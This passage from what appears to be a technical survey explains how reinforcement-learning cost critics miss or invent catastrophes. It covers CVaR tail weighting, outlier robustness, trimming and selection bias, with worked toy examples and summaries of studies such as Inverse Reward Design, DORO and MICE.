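Sometimes the hazard is absent from the data, or the designer never thought to penalise it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, so the designer's reward ignores lava. The test maps are 5% lava, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it.

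In a harder version, the robot receives 50 measurements for each square instead of the name of the terrain. The designer fits a reward predictor to examples of only dirt, grass and target squares, so its output for lava is arbitrary. The predicted reward for lava could be too high or too low, but a robot looking for high reward will head for lava wherever the prediction is high.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. On a map without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so the designer could have meant either. The robot samples many reward functions that fit the evidence and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them. Taking the worst case for each square separately is more cautious than taking it for the whole route, and it worked better because a single pessimistic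 sample was enough to make any one type of terrain look bad.

This kept the robot away from lava in the simple versions, but it worked less well when the robot first had to classify each square as one of the familiar terrains. The method's main drawback is that it penalises anything unfamiliar. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". The rule that stops the robot from missing the danger of lava therefore also creates a phantom catastrophe whenever it meets something new and harmless. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), examines environments where new features keep appearing.

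Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, studied a milder problem, where the agent knows the hazard but not the layout. Their agents learned to reach a goal on 5 × 5 grids with one lava square. Agents that performed perfectly on the training grids still entered the lava on new ones, and agents trained with a standard algorithm did so even after 1,000 training grids.

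The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise actions that lead straight into lava and used it to block them, which reduced the number of catastrophes. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the blocker solved fewer new grids than the agent without it, possibly because the classifier raised too many false alarms.

In CoinRun, a platform game, they found that combining five independently trained agents did not significantly reduce falls into lava. They suspect that the delay between a mistake and its consequence made the problem harder, because a bad jump makes the fall unavoidable several steps before the agent lands. When the agents had trained on ten levels, disagreement among their value estimates helped predict a fall one step ahead. It helped less with longer warning times or more training levels.

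Work on world models has found the same kind of miss. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes filters that learn about danger from futures simulated by a world model. Outside its training data, the model can generate impossible futures, such as one in which a robot close to failure suddenly appears in a safe position. The filter then rates the situation as safe, and can miss even types of failure it encountered in training.

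*When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that such optimistic predictions delay intervention when it is most needed. It also notes that a filter's predictions can agree with its training targets and still be wrong if both come from the same faulty world model. One existing remedy treats unfamiliar latents as unsafe, which, much like inverse reward design, reduces missed catastrophes but adds phantom ones.

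### Cautious logs, mixed data and human labels

Training on logs of cautious behaviour makes a cost model more prone to missed catastrophes than to phantom ones. Almost every recorded cost is zero, so the fallback value is close to zero and trends at the edge of the data are flat. Most outcomes in the logs are safe, which may be one reason a world model trained on them predicts more safe outcomes. The critic also has few or no high costs from which to extrapolate a phantom catastrophe. Its predictions for unfamiliar harmless states will usually be correct, but only because it predicts a low cost almost everywhere.

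Mixed offline data, collected from both good and bad policies, give the critic real disasters to learn from. The critic is then less likely to miss the hazards in the data, but blurring can still produce both phantom and missed catastrophes around each one. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) gathered this kind of experience where failures do no real harm, such as in simulators. Their agents then adapted to a new environment with fewer failures and higher rewards than the comparison methods.

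Too many failures in the training data can make a model predict phantom catastrophes. If 5% of the training states in the toy world were disasters, the average label would be 5, fifty times the true mean. If the critic predicted this average for every unfamiliar state, an agent with a limit of 1 on expected cost would reject them all.

Human labels tend to produce more phantoms than misses when disasters are rare, because there are so many harmless states to mislabel. Misses can outnumber phantoms if false warnings become so common that the agent learns to disregard real ones, as in Gallego's experiment. Labels also miss disasters when people do not recognise a hazard, and asking more people to check the same states won't help if none of them recognise it either.

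## How tail weighting changes the size and sign of errors

Tail weighting magnifies phantom and missed catastrophes by the same factor, so it does not favour either one by itself. Which error is larger depends on the estimates, above all on whether they vary more or less than the true costs.

### Equal magnification

If a critic marks 50 of the toy world's harmless states as costing 100 and gets everything else right, the estimated mean rises from 0.1 to 0.6. At α = 1%, the tail now holds 60 states at 100 and 40 at 0, so the estimated CVaR rises from 10 to 60. If the critic instead misses five of the ten disasters, the estimated mean falls to 0.05 and the CVaR to 5. In both cases the error in the CVaR is 1/α = 100 times the error in the mean.

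This follows from the minimisation formula. As long as no more than 100 states have a positive cost, the best threshold t is 0, and the formula reduces to the mean cost divided by α. Any error in the mean is therefore multiplied by 1/α, whether the estimate is too high or too low. The error relative to the true value stays the same, so the phantoms make both measures six times too high and the misses halve both.

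No error can grow by more than this factor. Write C for the true cost, Ĉ for the estimate and t* for the best threshold under the true costs. Then:

CVaR(Ĉ) ≤ t* + E[(Ĉ − t*)⁺] / α ≤ CVaR(C) + E[(Ĉ − C)⁺] / α

The last term is the average overestimate divided by α. Swapping C and Ĉ gives the matching limit for misses, the average underestimate divided by α.

The phantoms cause more error in this example because there are 50 of them and only five misses. This imbalance arises because there are so many harmless states, and it affects the mean just as much.

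The magnification matters when an agent weighs the cost against something that tail weighting doesn't change, such as average reward. To avoid the 50 phantoms, an agent would give up 0.5 units of reward if it subtracted the estimated mean cost from its reward, but 50 units if it subtracted the CVaR.

Many risk-averse agents apply CVaR within a single prediction instead of across states. Their distributional critic predicts a probability for each possible cost of an action, and the agent averages the worst part of that distribution. By the same arithmetic, if the critic wrongly puts 0.5% of the probability on a cost of 100, the action's mean cost rises by 0.5 and its CVaR at 1% rises by 50. Small misplaced probabilities are hard to avoid because the usual output layer gives every cost in the range a probability above zero.

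### When the tail is full

The equal treatment of the two errors ends when high costs fill the tail.

| Measure | True value | 50 phantoms | 5 misses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| CVaR at 10% | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| CVaR at 1% | 10 | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| CVaR at 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

At α = 0.1% the tail holds ten states, all of them real disasters. Phantoms at a cost of 100 cannot raise the CVaR, while five misses halve it. If costs have a known maximum and α is no larger than the base rate, any error in the CVaR is an underestimate. In the last column, phantoms replace the missed disasters in the tail, so the two errors cancel exactly.

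At α = 1%, 90 phantoms fill the tail. The estimated CVaR is then 100 and no longer distinguishes better policies from worse ones. If the critic marks the same 100 harmless states as disasters under every policy, a policy with no real disasters and a policy with 500 both have an estimated CVaR of 100, although their estimated means are 1 and 6. Because of the phantoms, an agent that minimises the CVaR has no reason to prefer the safe policy and may choose the one with 500 real disasters.

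Phantoms above the true maximum are even worse. A hundred of them, each with a cost of 200, fill the whole tail and displace the real disasters. The CVaR is then 200, even if the critic also rates all ten disasters as harmless.

### Noise raises CVaR and blurring lowers it

Learned estimates are usually slightly wrong in every state rather than badly wrong in a few. Even when these errors average to zero, they can bias the CVaR. If the predictions scatter around the true costs, they vary more than the true costs do, which can make the estimated CVaR too high. If the true costs scatter around the predictions, the predictions vary less, and the estimate can be too low.

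Suppose every true cost in a world is 0, and each prediction adds independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average prediction is still 0, but the CVaR at 1% is about 2.67, even though the true value is 0, because the worst hundredth of the predictions consists of the states with the most unfavourable noise. Adding the same noise to the original toy world raises its CVaR from 10 to about 12.4, because the 90 harmless states in the tail are now the ones with the highest noise.

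The bias follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The excess over a threshold, (x − t)⁺, is convex in x. Averaging over the noise at a fixed true cost C gives:

E[(C + noise − t)⁺ | C] ≥ (C − t)⁺

This holds for every threshold t, so noise cannot lower the expression whose minimum over t is CVaR, and therefore cannot lower CVaR. Small samples instead bias the estimate downward, because they contain too few correct costs, whereas noise makes the costs themselves wrong.

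Now suppose the critic is calibrated, meaning that among all states with the same prediction, the true costs average to that prediction. Predicting 0.1 for every state of the toy world is calibrated, since 0.1 is the true average. But the CVaR of these predictions is 0.1, and the true CVaR is 10. The same inequality applies with the roles reversed:

E[(C − t)⁺ | prediction] ≥ (prediction − t)⁺

The CVaR of calibrated predictions therefore never exceeds the true CVaR. Both results follow from Jensen's inequality and hold for any distributions of noise and costs with finite means.

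Real critics combine the two patterns. Training with squared error pulls each prediction towards the average cost of the states that the critic cannot tell apart, which produces the calibrated pattern and a CVaR that is too low. Random variation in the training sample and the network's initial weights scatters the predictions around that average, which pushes the CVaR back up.

The two biases can cancel. If a critic predicts 0.1 everywhere plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 3.7, its CVaR at 1% is 0.1 + 2.67 × 3.7, almost exactly the true value of 10. But noise alone determines which 100 states are in its tail, and those states include only 0.1 disasters on average.

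Narrowing the tail changes the balance between phantom and missed catastrophes. As α falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds about 1.8, 2.7 and 3.4 to the CVaR of a world without costs. Over the same range, predicting 0.1 everywhere makes the toy world's CVaR too low by 0.9, 9.9 and 99.9. Stronger tail weighting therefore makes misses the larger error when the noise is mild and the critic averages out rare hazards. If the noise consists of rare, huge errors, it acts like the 50 phantoms, and its effect grows with 1/α until those errors fill the tail.

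A distributional critic can avoid the blurring bias across the whole world but not in each state. If it cannot distinguish the toy world's states, its best prediction for every one of them is a 0.1% chance of a cost of 100. Pooling these predictions over all states gives the correct CVaR of 10. An agent that instead takes the CVaR state by state gets 10 in every state. Tail weighting therefore makes it overestimate the tail cost of the 9,990 harmless states by 10, while it underestimates that of the ten disasters by 90.

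### The effect of one extreme record

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, use a sensitivity function to measure how much a single data point can move an estimate of financial risk. They mix one chosen loss into the distribution with a small weight, divide the resulting change in the risk measure by that weight, and let the weight shrink to zero.

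They count losses as negative numbers. In terms of cost, with v for the border of the tail, their result for expected shortfall is:

S(c) = v + (c − v)⁺ / α − CVaR

An added cost below the border of the tail lowers the CVaR slightly, by the same amount whatever its size. Above the border, the effect rises linearly with the cost, with slope 1/α and no upper limit.

In the toy world v is 0 and the CVaR is 10, so S(0) = −10 and S(100) = 9,990. One extra state among 10,000 has a weight of about 1/10,000. Adding a harmless state therefore lowers the CVaR by 0.001, while adding a state with a cost of 100 raises it by about 1. A false record with a cost of 10,000 raises it by about 100, and one with a cost of a million raises it by about 10,000.

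Hiding a real loss has a limited effect. If the critic rates one disaster as harmless, the CVaR falls from 10 to 9, because only that disaster's contribution disappears. Hiding all ten brings it to 0, and it can go no lower. (This is a derivation from the toy world. The sensitivity function describes added points, not hidden ones.)

This asymmetry between phantoms and misses disappears if the designer caps the estimates at 100, since a phantom then adds 1 and a miss removes 1. It also shrinks if real losses are heavy-tailed, because a single missed loss may account for most of the true CVaR.

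Cont and colleagues illustrate the effect with 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio. The worst 1% of losses start at $8.887 million and average $9.291 million. By their formula, adding a scenario with a $20 million loss would raise that average by about $1.1 million, or 12%. The $8.887 million threshold would barely change, and by no more if the added loss were $200 million.

Using the border as the risk measure protects against phantoms but ignores the size of every loss beyond it. In the toy world, the border of the worst 1% is 0 whether there are ten disasters or none. Cont and colleagues prove that this conflict arises throughout a broad family of risk measures. Any measure in the family that never penalises diversification, meaning that the risk of two combined positions is at most the sum of their separate risks, is not robust when estimated directly from the data.

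Fitting a curve first does not solve the problem. If an analyst fits a normal distribution and calculates expected shortfall from its spread, the estimate's sensitivity to an added loss grows with the square of that loss. A critic that describes future cost by a mean and a variance probably has the same weakness, since one extreme training cost inflates the variance.

Cont and colleagues suggest a robust alternative that leaves out the most extreme losses and averages only the part of the tail between two levels. If those levels are 0.1% and 1%, the average leaves out exactly the toy world's ten disasters, and the estimate is 0.

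### Outliers in worst-case training

A false extreme can also damage training, because a tail-weighted learner learns mostly from the examples with the highest losses. The clearest experiments come from classification, not reinforcement learning. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to minimise the average loss on the worst fraction of examples, which is CVaR with prediction loss in place of cost. Such training is meant to protect small groups that ordinary training neglects.

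One of their datasets was COMPAS, with 5,049 training records for predicting whether a person will reoffend. CVaR training gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-off of four demographic groups, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. The CVaR loss fell steadily throughout, so the optimisation was working.

To test whether outliers were responsible, Zhai and colleagues trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples it fitted worst, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 examples, CVaR training performed well and stayed stable. They then flipped 20% of the labels at random. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, but CVaR training became inaccurate and unstable again.

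The flipped labels are the stronger evidence, since the removal step may also have discarded correct but difficult examples. An example with a wrong label produces a high loss as long as the model predicts the right answer, so the example stays in the tail and keeps pulling the model towards that label.

The remedy, also called DORO, drops the small fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each training batch and applies CVaR to the rest. The table shows percent accuracy for the worst-off group in each dataset.

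| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Trimming improved on plain CVaR in all three datasets, although the confidence intervals for CivilComments overlap. Tail weighting can also help despite outliers, since plain CVaR beat ordinary training on CelebA by more than 12 points. Trimming made training steadier too. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy between passes through the data was 11.5 points under plain CVaR and 4.0 with trimming.

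In a separate test on CelebA, the worst-off group's accuracy peaked at a trimming fraction ε of 0.5% and fell with more trimming. The smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of that dataset, so a slightly larger ε could remove it entirely if the model did badly on all its members.

Zhai and colleagues chose ε using validation data that listed each example's groups. Without this information, they found no satisfactory way to choose between models, and picking the one with the lowest CVaR, trimmed or untrimmed, did not work well. An agent with unlabelled cost data faces the same difficulty, because it has no information about which extreme costs belong to a real hazard.

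Zhai and colleagues proved guarantees for the model that minimises the trimmed risk exactly, but not for the algorithm they ran. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that nobody knows whether an algorithm can provably get close to that model, let alone quickly. They also consider the assumptions behind the guarantees unconventional, and note that the guarantees do not reduce to the standard ones for outliers when the allowance for changed conditions is zero.

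Their own method has an error bound and an efficient algorithm. If an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the training data, the error grows in proportion to √ε. But the method avoids the difficulty with CVaR instead of solving it. It protects against small shifts in the input data, which for the models it covers amounts to minimising the average loss plus a penalty on large weights. Those models are much simpler than a neural cost critic, since each prediction depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs.

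### Why trimming can delete real disasters

In *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk*, Bartl and Eckstein (2026) give a procedure for estimating CVaR itself. It starts with the plug-in estimate from the whole sample. It then splits the data into blocks, calculates a plug-in estimate for each, and takes two values near the middle of the sorted block estimates. If the whole-sample estimate lies outside the range between those two values, the procedure moves it to the nearer one. A few false extremes can distort only a few block estimates, so they have little influence on the two middle values.

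Large errors in the new estimate provably become exponentially less likely as the sample grows, even when losses are heavy-tailed and a small share of the data has been maliciously altered. The new estimate was compared with the plug-in estimate in a million simulations, each with 3,250 heavy-tailed losses and α = 10%. In 13,637 of them, the plug-in estimate was off by more than 1, compared with 1,568 for the new estimate. The plug-in estimate was sometimes off by more than 1,000%, while the new one was never off by more than 45%.

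With the toy world's costs, the same settings give a very different result. The estimate is 0 in about 86% of datasets, although only 4% of datasets contain no disaster. Bartl and Eckstein used 13 blocks of 250 losses and took the upper of the two values 60% of the way up the sorted list. A block of 250 runs has about a 78% chance of containing no disaster. Unless at least five of the 13 blocks contain one, the upper value is 0, and the procedure reduces the whole estimate to 0.

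This does not contradict the theorem, which applies only to much larger samples. With the constants Bartl and Eckstein give, the guarantee at α = 1% starts at about 504,000 runs, though they expect that better constants are possible. Each block would then hold about 40,000 runs and about 40 disasters. The method works when disasters are common enough to appear in most blocks, because the middle of the list then reflects the real danger.

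The problem with smaller samples affects any method that sees only the recorded costs. Two worlds could produce the same record of 10,000 costs, ten of them at 100, with the ten disasters real in the first world and produced by a faulty sensor in the second, where every true cost is 0. The method must report the same CVaR for both, although the correct value is 10 in the first and 0 in the second. If it reports 0, it misses the real disasters, and if it reports 10, it indicates a danger that doesn't exist in the second world. A method that protects against a given share of false extremes therefore also removes real disasters rarer than that share, unless the agent has other evidence, such as a repeat of the same run or a second sensor.

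The guarantees for trimming do not rule out this failure. Zhai and colleagues prove that the average cost in the worst-off group is at most the larger of three times the trimmed CVaR and a term that depends on the spread of the costs. In the toy world, trimming 0.1% of the states brings the CVaR to 0, but for groups with at least 1% of the states, the other term is about 30. The bound of 30 is correct, since the true worst case is 10, but it gives an agent no reason to think the ten disasters exist.

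### Overcaution with correct costs

A tail-weighted agent can also become too cautious even when every cost is correct. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) showed that standard risk-averse methods can overlook successful strategies because they learn only from the worst episodes.

Suppose an agent runs 100 episodes, reaches its goal in ten of them, and learns only from the worst ten (α = 10%). Those ten are all failures, so the agent gets no signal to repeat what worked. It can learn to fail less badly, for example by standing still, and never discover that reaching the goal reliably would also improve the tail. Greenberg and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the agent gets stuck at a poor policy this way.

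The solution was to start with the average over all episodes and gradually narrow the focus to the tail during training. Meanwhile, a separate component made difficult conditions appear more often so that the agent still learned to account for risk. The combination improved results in maze navigation, driving and resource allocation, including cases where the standard approach failed completely. Correcting the cost critic would not have helped, because the costs were not the source of the problem.

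Recent results from maze tasks show that tail weighting can have a large effect in either direction. Kang and Kwon (2026), in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, trained a simulated four-legged robot only on fixed datasets, with no trial and error. A distributional critic predicted the possible returns of several candidate actions, and the robot used a scoring rule to choose between them. (Low returns correspond to high costs.) Kang and Kwon changed only the scoring rule.

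The "teleport" task uses a maze containing teleporters with random effects. The maze in the "explore" task is ordinary, but the data are noisy and their outcomes vary widely. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, averaged over five random seeds, with standard deviations.

| Scoring rule | Teleport | Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 38 ± 7 | 84 ± 2 |
| CVaR | 54 ± 16 | 2 ± 1 |
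| Entropic risk | 44 ± 16 | 86 ± 4 |
| Average minus a variance penalty | 46 ± 8 | 85 ± 4 |
| Kang and Kwon's rule | 71 ± 7 | 93 ± 3 |

CVaR scored 16 points higher than the average return in one maze and failed almost completely in the other. None of the other five rules tested failed this badly in either maze, scoring between 25% and 40% on teleport and between 64% and 87% on explore. On a third task, with a simulated humanoid in a large maze, CVaR reached 83% and the average return 77%.

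Kang and Kwon tuned the CVaR level separately for each task, so 2% was the best success rate they found for CVaR on explore. CVaR at α = 100% is the average, which succeeded 84% of the time. Their search must therefore have left out levels close to 100%, so the result is evidence only against strong tail weighting on this task.

Their own rule failed in the same way when they made it more risk-averse. A parameter δ sets how much extra weight the rule gives to low returns. In its exact form, the rule multiplies the probability of the worst returns by up to δ + 1, which corresponds to 1/α in CVaR. On the first explore task, the success rate fell from 94% at δ = 2 (a factor of up to 3) to 91% at δ = 3, 65% at δ = 4 and 0% at δ = 5 (a factor of up to 6). The humanoid maze showed no such collapse even at δ = 10, so the safe amount of tail weighting depends on the task and its data.

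Kang and Kwon describe CVaR as overly conservative on explore, but we can't tell from a success rate alone whether phantom catastrophes caused this. The critic may have put too much probability on terrible returns. Or its predictions may have been accurate and the tail full of real failures, because almost every action in noisy data sometimes ends in failure. All actions would then have nearly the same CVaR, leaving the robot little basis for choosing between them.

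The critic's training is another possible explanation. Its targets included rewards from several recorded steps after each action, and in noisy data those steps may be poor. A good action followed by aimless wandering then looks like a failure, although a competent robot would have reached the goal. CVaR concentrates on such records, which an average would dilute. If so, the bad tail would be a phantom for the trained policy, even though every recorded return was real. Comparing the critic's predicted tail with returns from fresh runs of the trained policy would help to separate these explanations.

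## How policy search selects underestimated costs

An agent that searches for low-cost options tends to pick the ones whose costs it has underestimated. The chosen option therefore usually looks safer than it is, even if the estimates are correct on average. This selection bias from optimisation makes missed catastrophes more likely.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the lowest of the ten estimates is about 3.46 on average. The agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, so it underestimates that action's cost by about 1.54 on average. The average underestimate is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with 100.

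The bias does not depend on the errors being normal. Write c for the true cost of an action and e for the error in its estimate, with a mean of zero. Then:

E[minimum over actions of (c + e)] ≤ minimum over actions of E[c + e] = true minimum cost

The lowest estimate cannot be higher than the estimate for the action with the lowest true cost. That estimate is correct on average, so the lowest estimate is on average no higher than the lowest true cost. Plug-in CVaR is too low for the same reason, as shown earlier, except that the choice is among thresholds instead of actions.

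*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that chosen options tend to disappoint for this reason, even when the estimates are unbiased. In an example with three options, the average disappointment is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. These figures come from a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler, as the original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of a simulation error. The bias is largest when the options differ little compared with the noise. An agent facing rare disasters is often in this position, since the average costs of most actions are close to zero.

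Choosing the lowest estimate can also underestimate cost when the errors are not independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a result which implies that if m actions have the same true cost, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have mean squared error V, the lowest estimate is at least √(V / (m − 1)) too low. For ten actions and a mean squared error of 1, this minimum bias is 1/3, and the typical bias is larger.

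Rare disasters make the problem worse. Suppose each of ten actions leads to the toy world, and the agent has 200 recorded runs of each. As before, each set of 200 runs has an 82% chance of containing no disaster. The chance that all ten sets contain one is about one in 26 million, so the lowest estimate is almost always 0. Occasional large overestimates kept the average estimate correct, but the agent rejects the actions that have them.

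An agent that seeks reward under a cost limit has the same problem. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 2, the limit is 1, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1. Each action has a 16% chance of appearing to satisfy the limit, so there is an 82% chance that at least one does. The estimates that satisfy the limit are about 0.5 on average, a quarter of the true cost.

### How low estimates reach earlier states

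Q-learning, a standard method for training critics, repeats this selection at every update. In its cost version, the training target for an action is:

target = cost just met + γ × lowest estimated cost in the next state

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs slightly less weight, so an underestimate of the cost in the next state carries over to the estimate for the earlier action.

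Suppose a chain of states offers ten equally costly actions at each step, with fresh independent errors of standard deviation 1 and γ = 0.99. At the last state, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54 too low. One state earlier, discounting that error makes the targets 1.52 too low, and choosing the lowest of ten estimates adds another 1.54, for a total of 3.06. At the tenth state from the end, the total is 14.7, and in a very long chain it approaches 154. This calculation assumes that training never reduces the errors. If the critic cannot predict a negative cost, the underestimate cannot exceed the true cost.

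More data shrink the bias slowly. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, analysed a small problem in which the agent chooses a branch and then one of k actions with normally distributed rewards. Translated into costs, the agent underestimates the branch's cost by at least:

γ × σ × √(log k) / √(π × log 2 × N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes and N is the number of times the agent has tried each action. With ten actions, σ = 1 and γ close to 1, the bound is about 1.03 after one try of each action. A hundred tries of each action reduce it tenfold, to about 0.10.

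Van Hasselt and colleagues found the bias in DQN, a Q-learning agent with a neural network that learned to play Atari games. They compared its predictions with the rewards its final policy earned. In the six games they plotted, the predictions were consistently too high, sometimes by a wide margin, which corresponds to underestimating costs. In two games with extreme errors, the agent's scores fell when the overestimation began. These games are deterministic, so random outcomes could not have caused the errors.

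They also point out that if every value is wrong by the same amount, the ranking of actions does not change, so the policy need not get worse. Under a cost limit, a uniform error can still make the policy worse, because the agent compares the estimate with a fixed number. If every estimate is 5 too low, a policy with a true cost of 30 appears to satisfy a limit of 25.

### Actions absent from the data

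An agent that learns by trial and error can correct some of its underestimates. It chooses an action because the estimated cost is low, incurs the real cost, and raises its estimate in training. An agent that learns offline from a fixed record cannot correct them this way. If its updates include every possible action, they can rely on an estimate for an action that nobody has tried in that state.

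A curve-fitting experiment by van Hasselt and colleagues shows how missing data increase the bias. In each state, all ten actions had the same true value. The experiment fitted a separate curve to each action's true values at a few states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states for each action. The highest of the ten curves was above the truth almost everywhere, even though the data contained no noise. A more flexible curve matched all the sampled points but made larger errors between them, which increased the bias.

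The same thing can happen with costs in an offline record. Suppose a state has ten equally costly actions and the record covers only one. The estimate for that action is exact, while the estimates for the other nine have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of the ten estimates is about 4.5 too low on average, and an agent that chooses the action with the lowest estimate picks an unrecorded one 99.8% of the time.

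With cautious logs, unrecorded actions can have low predicted costs even without this noise. A critic trained almost entirely on zero costs tends to predict a cost near zero for anything unfamiliar, and selecting actions with low predicted costs then makes the underestimate larger.

### Underestimation in constrained learning

The most direct evidence for cost critics comes from Gao and colleagues, who measured the underestimation in two common algorithms and developed a method called MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation) to counter it. (CAL and COX-Q, which a later section covers, address the same bias.)

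CPO, one of the two algorithms, changes the policy in small steps and checks the predicted cost of each step against the limit. PID Lagrangian, the other, subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiple much as a thermostat adjusts heating. The critics in both algorithms predicted a lower cost than the average over 1,000 episodes.

Gao and colleagues attribute this underestimation to selection. When a policy exceeds the cost limit, training moves it towards actions with lower predicted costs, which favours actions whose costs are underestimated. The measurements fit this explanation but do not prove it. The critics in CPO and PID Lagrangian learn the expected cost under the current policy, not the cost of the next action with the lowest prediction, so the repeated minimum in Q-learning does not apply to them directly. A critic whose predictions start near zero would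 also underestimate costs until it caught up with the real values.

MICE stores unsafe states that the agent has visited, meaning those where it incurred a positive cost. It compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers and compares the current state with the ten most similar ones in memory. Each comparison gives a similarity score:

similarity = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

The score is 1 for an identical state, 0.5 at a distance of about 0.03 and 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. The intrinsic cost is the square root of the sum of the ten scores, after rescaling. Training multiplies the intrinsic cost by a factor β and adds it to the real cost, so the critic predicts higher costs near states where the agent has been harmed before.

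To prevent excessive caution, MICE adjusts β after each update:

new β = γⁿ × (old β − step size × (estimate − true cost) / intrinsic cost), or 0 if this is negative

The subtraction raises β when the critic's estimate is below the true cost and lowers it when the estimate is above. Since the true cost is unknown during training, the algorithm approximates it from episodes it has just run. The factor γⁿ shrinks as the number of updates n grows.

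Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four simulated walking or running tasks, with ten million training steps and six random seeds each. The cost limit was 25. They report learning curves, not a table of final costs. On the navigation tasks, MICE broke the limit much less than the comparison methods and earned similar or higher rewards. On the walking and running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its cost estimates were significantly higher than those of the other algorithms, and the average error in MICE's estimates approached zero.

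They also tried taking the higher prediction of two separately trained cost critics. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute this to the remaining correlation between the two networks. If both critics underestimate the same cost, the higher prediction is still too low.

These results are good evidence that raising cost estimates near known hazards can reduce violations when the agent meets those hazards often. Rare disasters are harder to prevent this way, because the memory is empty until the agent has had an accident and because adjusting β can remove protection the agent needs. In the toy world, most batches of 200 runs have a measured cost of 0. In those batches, a critic that correctly predicts 0.1 appears to overestimate, so MICE lowers β.

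The factor γⁿ weakens the correction further. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, the factor falls below 1% after about 460 updates. If the implementation follows the formula exactly, the intrinsic cost fades even when the critic still underestimates. Gao and colleagues' proof that the estimates converge to the true costs depends on this fading. The proof also assumes a lookup table instead of a neural network and infinitely many visits to every state and action. An ordinary critic would also converge under those two conditions.

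### Whether overestimates spread

Gao and colleagues argue that overestimates spread little through the updates because the policy avoids actions with high predicted costs. If so, an algorithm could raise cost estimates near hazards without making the agent much more cautious elsewhere.

The argument holds for an error that affects a single action. Suppose the predicted cost of one of ten actions in a state is 100 too high. The lowest of the ten estimates hardly changes, so neither does the earlier state's estimate. If training uses the expected cost under the policy, and the policy still picks the overestimated action 2% of the time, the error adds about 2 to the earlier state's estimate.

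If all ten estimates are 100 too high, the agent cannot avoid the error by switching actions. Even the lowest estimate is 100 too high, so the estimate for the earlier state becomes 99 too high. The error continues backwards until it reaches a state from which the agent can take another route. MICE produces errors of this kind because its intrinsic cost depends on the state and not on the action, so a false alarm in its memory would raise the estimates for every action in that state.

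Studies of double Q-learning confirm that pessimistic errors can spread. The method chooses the next action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with another, so the second set reassesses any action whose cost the first underestimates by chance. But the first set sometimes picks an action that does not have the lowest cost, and even an accurate estimate of that action's cost is then above the true minimum. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (Zhu and Rigotti, 2020) describes the resulting underestimation of reward, which is an overestimation of cost, as the method's drawback.

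In Döring and colleagues' example, this kind of pessimism can spread back to the starting state and make the agent reject the best branch. Ordinary Q-learning can fail on the same problem through optimism, by overestimating the value of a bad branch with noisy rewards.

An experiment with MICE also suggests that it matters where the overestimates occur. When Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the policies earned less reward. The agent also broke the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3, so adding more to the estimated cost did not reliably make it safer. Their claim about limited spread therefore holds for isolated errors on actions that the agent can avoid, but not for errors shared by all the actions in a state.

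### Selection bias combined with tail weighting

Shared errors also determine whether a tail-weighted agent overestimates or underestimates the cost of its chosen action. Noise within an action's outcomes raises its estimated CVaR, as shown in the previous section, but choosing the action with the lowest estimated CVaR biases that estimate downward.

Suppose each of ten actions has 1,000 equally likely outcomes, all with a true cost of 0. The critic's error for each outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent chooses the action with the lowest estimated CVaR at 1%. The results below follow from these assumptions, not from an experiment.

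If all the errors are independent, the ten highest estimates for an action average about 2.64. This average varies little between actions, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, because every action has nearly the same mixture of high and low errors. Choosing the lowest of the ten CVaRs therefore reduces the error by only about 0.2, leaving the chosen action's CVaR about 2.4 too high.

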